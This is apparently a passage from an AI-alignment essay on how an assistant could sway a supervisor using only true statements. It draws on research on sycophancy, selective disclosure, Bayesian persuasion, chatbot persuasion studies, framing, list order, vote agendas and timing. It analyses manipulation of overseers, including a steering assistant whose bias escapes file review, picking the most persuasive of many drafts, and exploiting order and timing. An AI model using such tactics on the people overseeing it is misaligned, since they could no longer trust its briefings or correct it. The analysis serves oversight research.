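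Delegation is not among the current priorities of Kosoy's research group, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory. *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, an undated funding proposal by Kosoy, lists three priorities: learning that exploits how complex things are built from simpler parts, agents that reason about their own computations, and situations with several agents. The second is partly about traps. The two papers Kosoy announced in 2025 are about other problems in learning theory.

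Kosoy's main proposal for aligning AI is now superimitation, which is still informal. The AI would work out what its user values and then pursue those values better than the user can. According to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, it would infer them only from the user's past before the AI begins to influence them, so it would have no incentive to change the user. If this can be made to work, the AI's goals won't depend on whether the supervisor's judgment stays sound through years of its briefings, because they will be based on what she valued before she read any.

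## Selective emphasis: choosing which true facts to report

Selective emphasis means choosing which true facts to present to move the reader toward one conclusion. Kosoy suggested treating a one-sided set of arguments as selected evidence, and the water filter briefings are simple enough to do this with numbers.

### A hundred true briefings

Suppose the filter is useless. Two new, accurate test findings arrive before each briefing, which has room for only one. The tests are noisy, so each finding favours the filter with probability 2/5, compared with 3/5 if the filter worked.

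Suppose also that the supervisor is a naive reader, who takes the facts shown as a fair sample. A favourable finding is (3/5)/(2/5) = 3/2 times as likely if the filter works as if it doesn't, so each one she reads multiplies her odds that it works by 3/2. Each unfavourable finding multiplies them by 2/3. These updates are easier to track in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, because they add instead of multiplying. On this scale, even odds are 0, a favourable finding adds ln(3/2), or about 0.405, and an unfavourable one subtracts the same amount.

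The sampling assistant picks one of the two findings at random. The steering assistant reports a favourable finding whenever there is one, so it fails only when both are unfavourable, which happens with probability 3/5 × 3/5 = 0.36. If the supervisor starts at even odds, this is what happens on average:

| | Sampling assistant | Steering assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of reporting a favourable finding | 0.40 | 0.64 |
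| Change in log-odds per briefing | (0.40 − 0.60) × 0.405 = −0.081 | (0.64 − 0.36) × 0.405 = +0.114 |
| Log-odds after 100 briefings | −8.1 | +11.4 |
| Odds after 100 briefings | about 3,300 to 1 against the filter | about 85,000 to 1 for the filter |

Luck rarely changes which way the reader leans. The sampling assistant's reader ends up leaning the wrong way in less than 2% of cases, and the steering assistant's reader ends up leaning the right way in less than 0.2%.

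The supervisor would find it hard to catch the steering assistant by reviewing her files. They would contain about 64 favourable findings and 36 unfavourable ones. An honest assistant reporting on a filter that worked would have given her about 60 and 40.

If the assistant steered only 42 per cent of the briefings and chose findings at random for the rest, favourable and unfavourable findings would balance, and the overseer would learn nothing from a hundred accurate reports. Even steering every briefing is only a mild departure from random choice, about a third of a nat (the unit researchers use to compare policies) per briefing.

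### A chatbot that agrees with its user

The probabilities in this example come from *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* by Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), who used them to study a different kind of selection. They wanted to explain why some people become dangerously sure of outlandish beliefs after long conversations with chatbots. They report that the Human Line Project has documented almost 300 such cases. The suspected cause is usually sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear, which training on human feedback encourages.

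In their model, an ideally rational user talks to a bot about a question with two possible answers, such as whether vaccines are safe. Each round has four steps:

1. The user voices an opinion, chosen at random according to her current beliefs. If she is 70 per cent sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70 per cent of the time.
2. The bot privately draws two relevant facts. Each supports the truth with probability 3/5 and the falsehood with probability 2/5.
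3. The bot decides what to report. With probability π, it reports whatever will most strengthen the opinion she has just voiced. Otherwise, it reports one of the two facts at random.
4. The user updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule.

Chandra and colleagues started the user at even odds, ran each conversation for 100 rounds and counted how often she became at least 99 per cent sure of the falsehood. They tried values of π from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, with 10,000 simulated conversations for each.

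At first they let the bot lie. With a naive user, the rate of false certainty rose from almost nothing at π = 0 to one half at π = 1, where the bot only repeats whichever opinion the user voiced first. To check that the agreement mattered, and not just the lying, they also tested a bot that made things up at random. This random bot misled fewer users at every π above zero.

They then restricted the bot to true statements. Suppose a user says she has doubts about the flu shot, and the day's true headlines are that a study found no link between vaccines and autism and that a child had a severe allergic reaction. The "factual" sycophant can't invent a study that found a link, but it can choose to tell her about the allergic reaction. The restriction lowered the rate of false certainty, but the rate still rose with π and was significantly above the impartial bot's even at π = 0.1.

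To become more than 99 per cent confident in the falsehood, the user must hear 12 more facts for it than for the truth, because 1.5¹² is about 130 and 1.5¹¹ is about 86. With an impartial bot, the chance that she ever gets there is (2/3)¹², or just under 0.8 per cent. With a factual bot that always agrees with her, it is about 15 per cent.

At the start, when the user considers the truth and the falsehood equally likely, the factual bot does no harm on average. It looks for facts on each side half the time, and 40 per cent of the facts it reports support the falsehood, the same share as if it chose facts at random. But once the user is about 71 per cent sure of the falsehood, she voices it so often that more than half of the facts she hears support it, and from then on she tends to become surer of it. Three misleading facts in a row at the start are enough to take her past that point.

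Unlike the steering assistant, this bot doesn't aim for a particular verdict. It leads most users to the truth, and faster than an impartial bot would, because it looks for facts that support their opinions, including the correct ones. The steering assistant would make almost every naive reader more than 99 per cent certain of the falsehood, after about 43 briefings on average. So an agreeable assistant is mainly dangerous to a supervisor who leans the wrong way early on, while an assistant that steers toward a particular verdict is dangerous to any naive supervisor.

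### Warning the user

Chandra and colleagues also studied an informed user, who knows that the bot may be sycophantic but not how often. She starts by treating every value of π as equally likely and revises her estimate as the conversation goes on. When the bot agrees with her suspiciously often, she discounts what it reports.

The warning lowered the rate of false certainty at every level of sycophancy. With the lying bot, the rate was significantly above the impartial baseline only for π between 0.1 and 0.5. It declined from 0.6 upwards because users could recognise the bot by its constant agreement. With the factual bot, the rate was above the baseline from 0.2 upwards. The factual bot also misled informed users more often than the lying bot did. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selected facts are harder to detect statistically than invented ones. If they are right, a supervisor who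 is alert to sycophancy is safer with an assistant that sometimes lies than with one that reports only selected facts.

However, an informed user's risk is small in absolute terms. She understands the bot perfectly except that she doesn't know π. If she starts from even odds, Ville's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, implies that her chance of ever reaching odds of 99 to 1 for a falsehood is at most 1 in 99, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she thought possible. Chandra and colleagues reply to this sort of point by quoting OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, who remarked that 0.1 per cent of a billion users is still a million people. That is a fair worry for a company with a billion users, but a 1-in-99 risk would be quite good for one supervisor and one filter. The more serious worry is that real supervisors don't understand their assistants perfectly.

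### When silence gives a seller away

Economists have an older argument that selective reporting should fail against sensible readers. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) imagined a salesman who can withhold facts but can't misstate them, and a buyer who can tell when the salesman is withholding something. He proved that the salesman ends up disclosing everything that matters to the buyer's decision.

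Suppose quality runs from 1 to 10. A salesman whose product is a 10 will prove it. Buyers can then infer that a silent salesman has a 9 at best, so a salesman with a 9 does better by proving that, and so on down to 1. Economists call this unravelling. Milgrom credits Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument.

Milgrom's own proof is shorter. Any salesman can get the buyer to value the product correctly by disclosing everything, so no salesman accepts a lower valuation. The buyer's valuations are also right on average, so the buyer could overvalue some products only by undervaluing others. Since the buyer undervalues none, every valuation is correct.

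If this applied to the briefings, it would largely answer the worry about selective emphasis, because the supervisor could treat every missing test as a failed test and the assistant would gain nothing by leaving one out. But the buyer in Milgrom's proof can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know", which Milgrom calls an extreme assumption. The buyer also knows which way the salesman wants to influence the decision and has time to take everything in, whereas the supervisor is reading a briefing because she doesn't have that time.

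Milgrom therefore also considered a buyer who can take in only k of the salesman's N facts. In one equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its strategy, the salesman reports the k most favourable facts and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst of those. This buyer isn't fooled, but may learn much less than one who could take in all N facts.

The steering assistant is this salesman with k = 1 and N = 2. Suppose the supervisor knows its rule exactly. She will read a favourable finding with probability 0.84 if the filter works and 0.64 if it doesn't, so a favourable finding should multiply her odds by only 21/16. She will read an unfavourable finding only if both findings were unfavourable, so it should multiply her odds by 4/9. After a hundred briefings about a useless filter, her log-odds against it average 11.8, or about 130,000 to 1, which makes her surer of the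 truth than she would be if the assistant had chosen findings at random.

This advantage disappears if the assistant has more findings to choose from. The table gives the average log-odds after a hundred one-finding briefings about a useless filter:

| Findings to choose from | Naive reader | Informed reader who knows the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.1 against | 8.1 against |
| 2 | 11.4 for | 11.8 against |
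| 5 | 34.2 for | 9.2 against |
| 10 | 40.1 for | 1.9 against |

With ten findings, the assistant nearly always has a favourable one to report whether or not the filter works, so even a reader who makes no mistakes learns very little. After a hundred briefings, her odds against the filter working are only about 6 to 1.

The informed reader must also be right about the rule the assistant uses to choose findings. Suppose the filter works and an honest assistant chooses between two findings at random, but the supervisor is convinced that it is steering her. She gives favourable findings too little weight and unfavourable ones too much, and after a hundred honest briefings she puts the odds, on average, at about ten million to 1 against the filter working. So she can't protect herself just by assuming that the assistant is steering her.

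She might instead treat both kinds of assistant as equally likely. Suppose 64 of the hundred findings she reads are favourable. That number is typical of a steering assistant reporting on a useless filter, and close to what a sampling assistant would report on a working one. Her odds that the filter is useless are then about 1.4 to 1, close to where they started. The steering assistant hasn't deceived her, but it has kept her from learning much from a hundred accurate findings.

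### A prosecutor who hides nothing

A persuader can benefit even when the audience is perfectly rational and sees every result. The main example in *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) is a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. Both believe the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3. The prosecutor chooses which investigation to run but must report its result honestly, and the judge knows exactly how the investigation works.

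The judge acquits everyone if there is no investigation and convicts 30 per cent of defendants if the investigation is perfect. The prosecutor can get more convictions with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent. It incriminates 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 60 per cent of all defendants. Half of those are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. If the investigation incriminated any more innocent people, the judge would acquit.

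So the judge convicts 60 per cent of defendants while knowing that only 30 per cent are guilty. The judge's decisions are right 70 per cent of the time, as often as if the judge had acquitted everyone without looking at the evidence.

An assistant that decides which tests to order is in the prosecutor's position. Suppose 30 per cent of filters like this one work, and the supervisor approves a filter if she is at least 50 per cent sure it works. The assistant can order a test that passes every working filter and three in seven useless ones. The supervisor sees the result, interprets it correctly, and approves 60 per cent of filters. The test might well be a standard one that she has ordered before.

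The prosecutor can change how often the judge convicts, but can't make the judge overestimate guilt on average. The judge's belief in guilt is 50 per cent after an incriminating result and zero otherwise, so its average is still 30 per cent. Any investigation that the judge understands leaves this average unchanged. Whether this counts as corrupting a supervisor depends on the comparison. Her approval decisions are less accurate than they would be with a better test, but no less accurate than with no test.

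### How sceptical people are

Real readers are less sceptical than Milgrom's buyer. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a laboratory game in which a sender could disclose or withhold private information. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Withholding would have been pointless if receivers had assumed the worst about silence, but many were "insufficiently skeptical" unless they got repeated feedback. Senders anticipated this, and their predictions of what receivers would do were accurate on average.

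Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026), in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, tested selection rather than concealment, with 414 students in New York. An urn was equally likely to be red or yellow, and held balls marked A, B, C or D. In a red urn, 45 per cent of the balls were As and 10 per cent were Ds, and in a yellow urn these shares were reversed. The sender saw the colour, drew N balls and could show the receiver up to K of them. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses about the colour, and senders earned more when receivers thought red was more likely. K was 1 or 3, and N was K, 10 or 50.

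Their theory predicts the same pattern as the table of findings above. With room to report three balls, the correlation between the colour and a perfectly rational receiver's guess should rise from 0.70 when the sender has three balls to 0.85 when the sender has ten, then fall to 0.24 with fifty. With room to report only one, the correlation should fall from 0.48 with three balls to 0.45 with ten and 0.05 with fifty.

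Senders showed only about two thirds of what they could have shown when they had no choice of balls, but when they could select, they showed nearly everything they were allowed to and chose the best balls. On a scale where A counts 4 and D counts 1, the average ball shown rose from 2.31 with one ball to 3.63 with ten. Because senders who can select already fill nearly all the available space, a rule that forces them to fill it would do almost nothing about selection.

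The receivers became more sceptical as the sender had more balls to choose from, but they remained too optimistic in every version of the game. Their mistakes about selected evidence were about as large as those about concealed evidence. Selection did more damage overall because it was far more common.

Contrary to the theory's prediction, a minority of senders consistently refrained from showing their best balls when the urn was yellow, apparently because they didn't want to deceive anyone. This made the messages more informative. An AI might have similar scruples, but limiting it to actions the overseer might take wouldn't give it any.

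The receivers also had advantages that the supervisor lacks. Farina and colleagues told them how many balls the sender had drawn and, after each of the 30 rounds, showed them the true colour and all of those balls. The supervisor doesn't know how many findings the assistant left out, and she may wait years to learn whether the filter worked.

### Passing on only genuine research

Selection can also mislead people who have some independent information. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) models scientists who investigate whether a new option is better than an old one, which it slightly is. They run trials, share their results and gradually tend towards the right answer. A policymaker hears from some of these scientists and from a propagandist, who passes on only genuine studies in which the new option happened to do badly. The policymaker can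 become confident that the old option is better even while the scientists settle on the right answer.

The propagandist does best when the question is hard and many scientists are each running small studies on it. Suppose the new option succeeds 55 per cent of the time and the old one 50 per cent. In ten trials, the new option will succeed fewer than five times about 26 per cent of the time. So if a hundred laboratories run ten trials each, the propagandist has about 26 misleading studies to pass on. If one laboratory runs all thousand trials, the chance of a misleading result is less than one in a thousand, and there is no other study to choose from.

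This is worrying because scientists often have good career reasons to run many small studies. Weatherall and colleagues note that low-powered studies are a nuisance in ordinary science but a powerful tool for a propagandist. In their model, hearing from more scientists helped policymakers, especially if they counted each study only once when it reached them by two routes.

The water filter example suits a selective assistant because the results are mixed and come from many small tests, each of which can come out favourable by chance. The supervisor would do better with a few large tests, even with the same total number of samples.

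### Persuasion by many facts

Experiments suggest that supplying a lot of facts is one of the main ways chatbots persuade people. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, later published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to language models about political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. The researchers told the model which side to argue and randomly assigned it one of eight strategies, such as telling stories, appealing to moral values or giving information.

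Giving information worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the researchers simply told the model to be as persuasive as it could. Each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims explained 44 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect across all conditions. Tailoring arguments to the individual, a common worry, added less than one point.

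These numbers don't prove that each extra claim causes the extra persuasion, since the researchers randomised the instructions and not the number of claims. A model that makes more claims may also be more persuasive for other reasons. But the pattern held across different models, prompts and training methods, so it is probably not due to chance.

One part of the study bears on the support assumption. The researchers trained a separate model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, they had a language model write at least twelve possible replies and sent the one that scored highest. The language model might have sent any of these replies anyway, so the method stayed within that model's support. For the open-source models, selection alone added 2.3 points. It took the small Llama model from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with a version of GPT-4o. Models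 that their developers had already trained extensively gained only about 0.6 points, perhaps because their replies varied less.

Hackenburg and colleagues used a language model to check 466,769 of the claims, validated a sample against professional fact-checkers, and rated 81 per cent of the claims as accurate. But instructions that made models more persuasive often made them less accurate. When the researchers told a recent version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, the accurate share of its claims fell from 78 to 62 per cent.

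The falsehoods don't seem to have caused the persuasion, though. When the researchers told a large Llama model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but did not become significantly more persuasive. When they controlled for the total number of claims, the number of inaccurate ones had no detectable effect on persuasion. If that is right, a rule against lying would barely weaken a political persuader, because there are usually plenty of true facts to support either side.

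A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with human persuaders, including world champion debaters who chose the issues and had paid time to research them. AI moved opinion 4.6 points further than these debaters. None of the 275 people who argued against it in the first two experiments reliably beat it.

The AI's replies were more than five times as long as the debaters', and it sent them almost instantly. When the researchers made it write at human length and speed, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and its advantage over the best debaters disappeared. Across 13 human and AI conditions, the number of claims explained 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims explained only 75 per cent. People could hardly tell when a persuader was making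 inaccurate claims.

This suggests that limiting how much an assistant writes would help, but the slowed-down AI was still about as persuasive as champion debaters, which is persuasive enough to do harm. A short limit also makes selective emphasis easier, as the table of findings shows, because the assistant leaves out more facts for each one it reports.

### Misleading people with true statements

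In all these conversations, the persuader was free to lie. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tried to stop it from lying. American participants each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, and then discussed it with a language model that argued for or against it. Fact-checking classified about nine in ten of the theories as false.

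An ordinary version of GPT-4o that was allowed to lie raised belief in the theory by 11.9 points when it argued for it and lowered belief by 12.9 points when it argued against it. The researchers then told the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It still lowered belief by 11 points when it argued against the theory, about as much as before, but it raised belief by only 4.55 points when it argued in favor.

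Part of this drop occurred because the model didn't always follow its instructions. In about 15 per cent of the conversations where it was supposed to promote the theory, it didn't, and often ended up arguing against the theory as it laid out the facts. In the conversations where it did follow its instructions, it still kept 64 per cent of its earlier effect.

About 6 per cent of the model's claims were still false by the researchers' count, so this isn't a pure test of selection. But the model raised belief by about 5 points even in the most accurate quarter of these conversations. Costello and colleagues call its method paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. It emphasised suggestive facts, left out context and put true claims side by side so that they implied something false.

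This is evidence that requiring a model to be truthful helps, but the requirement probably helps more with conspiracy theories than it would with the filter. Few good true facts support chemtrails, the supposed mind-control chemicals in aircraft trails, so a model that has to stick to the truth soon runs short of them. The steering assistant has a favourable finding available 64 per cent of the time, and more often if the laboratory sends more results.

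### How long the effect lasts

Real people forget, but the reader's arithmetic counts a fact she read in January just as much in December. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people in the 2025 political experiments retained 36 to 42 per cent of the original change in opinion. In the 2026 comparison with human persuaders, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

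So a single one-sided conversation probably does little lasting damage to most people's judgment, but the shifts could accumulate in a supervisor who reads a new briefing every month. If each briefing moved her by 10 points and 40 per cent of the accumulated shift survived until the next, her view just after each briefing would eventually settle nearly 17 points from where it started. That assumes the shifts add up and fade at a constant rate, which these experiments weren't designed to measure. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the real-world consequences may depend on how often people talk to AI.

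Corrections can also undo some of the damage. After the conversations in which GPT-4o was free to lie, Costello and colleagues told participants that it had misled them and had another copy of the model rebut its false claims. Belief in the conspiracy theory fell to slightly below where it had started. This remedy works on lies because they are specific claims that can be rebutted. If the supervisor learned that her assistant had been steering her, a fact-checker could check all hundred briefings and find no errors. To correct them, somebody would have to search the laboratory's files for the hundred findings that the assistant left out.

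## Framing, order and timing: the same content presented differently

Suppose the supervisor prevents omissions by requiring every briefing to include all the findings. The assistant still chooses their framing (the wording and the reference point they are compared against), their order, and when to send the briefing. Anyone who compared two versions that differed only in these ways would find the same facts in both.

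Framing, order and timing are harder to distinguish from selective emphasis when readers are busy. A briefing may include a failed test on page 40, but a supervisor who stops at page 10 won't know about it. If the briefing arrives the day after she signs the approval, she won't know about the test when she signs.

Wording, order and timing are hard to restrict with any limit based on what the overseer might do, because she has to choose them too and has probably used most of the reasonable options over the years.

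### Six hundred lives described two ways

The best-known framing experiment is about a disease. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students at two universities to imagine that the United States was preparing for an outbreak likely to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes. One group of 152 read about lives saved, and another group of 155 read about deaths:

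| Wording | Certain option | Chose it | Gamble | Chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people will be saved | 72% | 1/3 chance that 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that nobody is | 28% |
| Deaths | 400 people will die | 22% | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that 600 do | 78% |

Support for the certain option fell by 50 percentage points when the wording changed from lives saved to deaths, even though 200 people survive on average under every option.

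Tversky and Kahneman explain this by proposing that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each further gain or loss counts for less than the one before. The difference between winning $10 and $20 feels larger than the difference between winning $110 and $120. Saving 200 people for certain therefore feels better than a one-in-three chance of saving 600. When the same outcomes are described as deaths, the last 200 deaths add less horror per death than the first 400, so a two-in-three chance of 600 deaths feels less bad than 400 certain ones.

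Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians as among students. Many Labs, a large replication project, ran the problem again in 2014 with 36 groups of participants and found the same pattern at roughly half the original strength.

Other frames would suit an assistant writing about a water filter even better. Tversky and Kahneman describe an unpublished study of a hypothetical vaccine that cuts the chance of catching a disease from 20 to 10 per cent. People found the vaccine more attractive when it was described as fully effective against one of two equally common strains than when it was described as effective in half of cases. An assistant could report that a filter halves the risk of illness or that it completely removes one of two equally dangerous contaminants, and if both are true, the supervisor might have written either.

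An assistant can also choose whether to present two decisions together or separately. In another of the experiments, 150 people made two choices at once:

- a sure gain of $240, or a 25 per cent chance of $1,000
- a sure loss of $750, or a 75 per cent chance of losing $1,000

Seventy-three per cent of people chose the sure gain and the risky loss, which together give a 25 per cent chance of winning $240 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $760. Only 3 per cent chose the opposite combination, which gives a 25 per cent chance of winning $250 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $750, so it is $10 better whether they win or lose. When the researchers showed the combined odds and amounts to 86 other people, all of them chose the better combination. A supervisor who approves a budget on Monday and a repair plan on Thursday could make the same mistake even if every report they received was accurate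 and complete.

### Whether the two descriptions are equivalent

The two versions of the disease problem are not as clearly equivalent as Tversky and Kahneman thought. The statement that 200 people will be saved leaves open what happens to the other 400, so a reader could take it to mean that at least 200 will be saved. The statement that 400 will die also leaves the rest open, but there a reader would naturally worry that more might die. Someone who reads the statements this way has a good reason to choose differently in the two versions, because the certain option is better in the first than in the second.

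This defence doesn't cover all of the experiments. In one, Tversky and Kahneman offered people a 25 per cent chance of winning $30 or a 20 per cent chance of winning $45, and 42 per cent chose the $30. In another version, the game had a 75 per cent chance of ending at once with nothing. Participants had to choose in advance whether they would receive a certain $30 or an 80 per cent chance of $45 if they got past that stage. The overall chances and prizes are the same as in the first version, since 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.20, and the researchers stated every probability, but 74 per cent chose the $30. A tenth of the participants played for real money.

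A second reason to doubt that frames are equivalent is that a writer's choice of frame can be evidence of what the writer thinks. Suppose 90 per cent of the water samples passed. The supervisor's colleagues write "90 per cent passed" four times in five if they believe the filter works, and two times in five if they doubt it. Otherwise they write "10 per cent failed". A believer is therefore twice as likely as a doubter to write "90 per cent passed". If the colleagues' beliefs are reliable, a reader who starts at even odds and sees that wording should move to 2 to 1 in the filter's favour. This is a log-odds shift of 0.69, compared with 0.405 for a favourable test finding in the earlier example.

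Her inference is sensible when her colleagues are writing. If the assistant writes "90 per cent passed" every time, she can no longer learn anything from the wording, but she will keep updating on it unless she knows this. So the assistant can influence her judgment whether or not the frames are equivalent, by exploiting a mistake in her reasoning if they are and a good habit if they aren't. Teaching her to ignore wording would help in the first case, but in the second she would also lose some information from honest colleagues.

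### Summaries that change the tone

Language models alter the framing of what they summarise even when nobody wants them to. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025) found that summaries had a different sentiment from their source in 26.42 per cent of cases, averaged across the models tested.

In an earlier version of the same study, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four models summarise 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled each original and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. When GPT-3.5-turbo wrote the summaries, the summary's label differed from the original's for 24.8 per cent of interviews and 16.0 per cent of reviews.

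Nearly all of these changes were to or from neutral. GPT-3.5-turbo turned positive into negative, or the reverse, in only 0.2 per cent of interviews and 1.6 per cent of reviews. Its changes to the reviews also nearly balanced out, with 7.9 per cent of the summaries more positive than the original and 8.1 per cent more negative. Someone who read hundreds of these summaries would often get the tone of a review wrong but would still get about the right impression of the reviews overall. The small Phi-3-mini model, however, made 23.8 per cent of reviews more negative and only 10.7 per cent more positive, mostly by toning down praise. Nobody designed it to do this, but its readers would get a worse impression of the electronics than the customers had.

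These figures don't isolate framing. A summary has to leave things out, so its tone can change because the model dropped a complaint. Some of the counted changes are also probably mistakes by the labelling model. The tested models are mostly small, and all are well behind current ones.

The same research included an experiment in which 70 people read either original product reviews or summaries of them. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, readers of the summaries said they would buy the product in 84 per cent of cases, compared with 52 per cent for readers of the originals. The difference is 32 percentage points, so readers of the summaries were about 62 per cent more likely to say they would buy, not 32 per cent more likely as the university states.

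The researchers picked examples with extreme changes, such as negative to positive, so this is weak evidence about the effect of a typical summary. It is better evidence about an assistant that is trying to sway its reader, because a model that writes a glowing summary of a bad review about once in fifty attempts could write many drafts and send that one.

Alessa and colleagues also tried 18 ways of reducing these problems, including instructing the model not to alter the sentiment. Some helped particular models with particular tasks, but UC San Diego reports that none worked for every model and task, and that some made the models less reliable in other ways.

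### Writing with an opinionated assistant

An AI can also frame an issue by suggesting how to finish the overseer's sentences. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues tested this in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023). They asked 1,506 people to write in a mock online discussion about whether social media is good for society. One group wrote unaided. The others saw suggested continuations from a language model configured to argue that social media is either good or bad for society. The suggestions changed what people wrote, and a survey afterwards found that their opinions had also shifted towards the side the model argued.

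*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an explanation for this. Its participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant had already determined which ideas they considered. Someone with mixed feelings about social media can sincerely agree with ten points in its favour and never think of the ten against it. The paper warns that its evidence is not strictly causal, and that its conclusions apply most strongly to assistants with a built-in opinion.

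This is partly selection again, although the assistant selects ideas for the writer to consider and withholds no facts. She could have thought of the other ideas herself. It is also partly timing, because the suggestions arrive while she is still forming a view.

*How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) gives some idea of how often people correct wording that doesn't suit them. A representative sample of 1,501 British adults gave their opinions on political propositions as a rating, as bullet points or as a paragraph. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then turned each opinion into a paragraph, and the researchers asked participants to edit it until it reflected what they thought. Participants changed only 23 per cent of the paragraphs, and usually by very little. The typical edited paragraph scored 0.96 on a scale where 1 means no change.

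Where an overseer guides an AI by correcting its drafts, every sentence she leaves alone counts as approval, whether she liked the wording, didn't notice it, or just thought the sentence was accurate. The text also goes into the files under her name. If designers later use those files to estimate what she would write, they will treat the AI's phrasing as hers. In this way, an AI can add to the set of actions that a support limit allows it.

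### What comes first in a list

Ranking experiments suggest that order can matter a great deal. In 2015, Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson had undecided voters research candidates with a mock search engine. Everyone could open the same web pages, but the ranking favoured one candidate, the other or neither. A later replication, *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, recounts that biased rankings shifted voting preferences by as much as 80 per cent in some demographic groups. Those were the most susceptible groups, so the figure is a poor guide to the effect on most people. Researchers have since replicated the effect several times, at least in part.

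In an experiment with more than 2,000 Americans, the 8.6 per cent who noticed that the results were biased shifted, on average, even further than the rest. The replication suggests that this may be because people trust computers too much. Alternatively, those who noticed may have read the top results more carefully and so taken in more one-sided material. Either way, an overseer who suspects bias may still be swayed by it.

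But the ranking experiments don't show that order matters for someone who reads everything, because people tend to open the first few results and ignore the rest. *Loading… loading… The influence of download time on information search* lists ranking among the things that affect whether people reach information at all. If skipping the lower results is the main reason for the effect, an assistant can get a reader to miss certain pages by ranking them low, without removing them from the list. The same applies to a social media feed.

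*Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* provides a better test of order alone. Its participants, nearly all laypeople, judged pairs of similar legal cases that provoke different intuitions. Everyone judged both cases, in one order or the other, and the order made a statistically significant difference to their judgments. One explanation is that people like to be consistent, so they feel bound to decide the second case the same way as the first. A supervisor who has to rule on a harmless shortcut and a dangerous one may therefore rule differently on the dangerous one if the assistant sends it second.

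Repetition may strengthen these effects. *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)* reports that repeated exposure to similarly biased online content can increasingly shift opinions and voting preferences. An assistant that writes every briefing would routinely provide such exposure.

### The order of votes

Sometimes order determines a decision even though nobody misreads anything. Suppose a board of three has to replace, repair or keep the filter, and the members rank the options like this:

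| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Replace | Repair | Keep |
| Member 2 | Repair | Keep | Replace |
| Member 3 | Keep | Replace | Repair |

The board prefers replacing to repairing, repairing to keeping, and keeping to replacing, each by two votes to one. It votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third. If the first vote is between replacing and repairing, replacing wins and then loses to keeping. If it is between repairing and keeping, repairing wins and then loses to replacing. Whichever option the secretary saves for the second vote wins. The members could anticipate this and vote tactically, which would change the outcome, but the secretary's order would still determine it.

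Charles Plott and Michael Levine studied agendas of this kind for a practical purpose. They belonged to a large flying club that had to choose its fleet of aircraft by majority vote at a single meeting. The members disagreed strongly about the few hundred fleets still under consideration, and Plott and Levine had a chance to shape the agenda. In *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), they concluded from their experiments that, within a range of circumstances, it seems possible to control a group's decision by controlling only the agenda, though they did not know how wide that range was.

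Committees don't seem to defend themselves very well against a chair who controls the order of votes. In *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, Fischbacher and Schudy let the chair of a laboratory committee choose the order in which members voted on a series of proposals. Chairs arranged the order in their own favour, and the other members punished them only weakly, partly because chairs were more likely than other members to return support.

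A single supervisor who ranks the three options consistently is protected, because her favourite wins every comparison in any order. She loses this protection if her preferences depend on what she has just decided, as the legal experiments suggest they sometimes do. A committee that settles disagreements by voting also lacks it, and designers might well have a committee oversee an AI as a safeguard.

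### Parole rulings before and after lunch

The most famous evidence that timing affects judgment comes from Israeli parole boards. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) examined 1,112 rulings that eight experienced judges made over 50 days, each divided into three sessions by two meal breaks. Judges ruled in the prisoner's favour about 65 per cent of the time at the start of a session. The rate fell nearly to zero by the end, then returned to about 65 per cent after the break. Danziger and colleagues suggested that repeated decisions tired the judges, who then chose the easy option of leaving the prisoner where he was.

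There are good reasons to doubt that overseers refuse almost every request they review just before lunch. If they did, an assistant could get almost any request refused by submitting it then.

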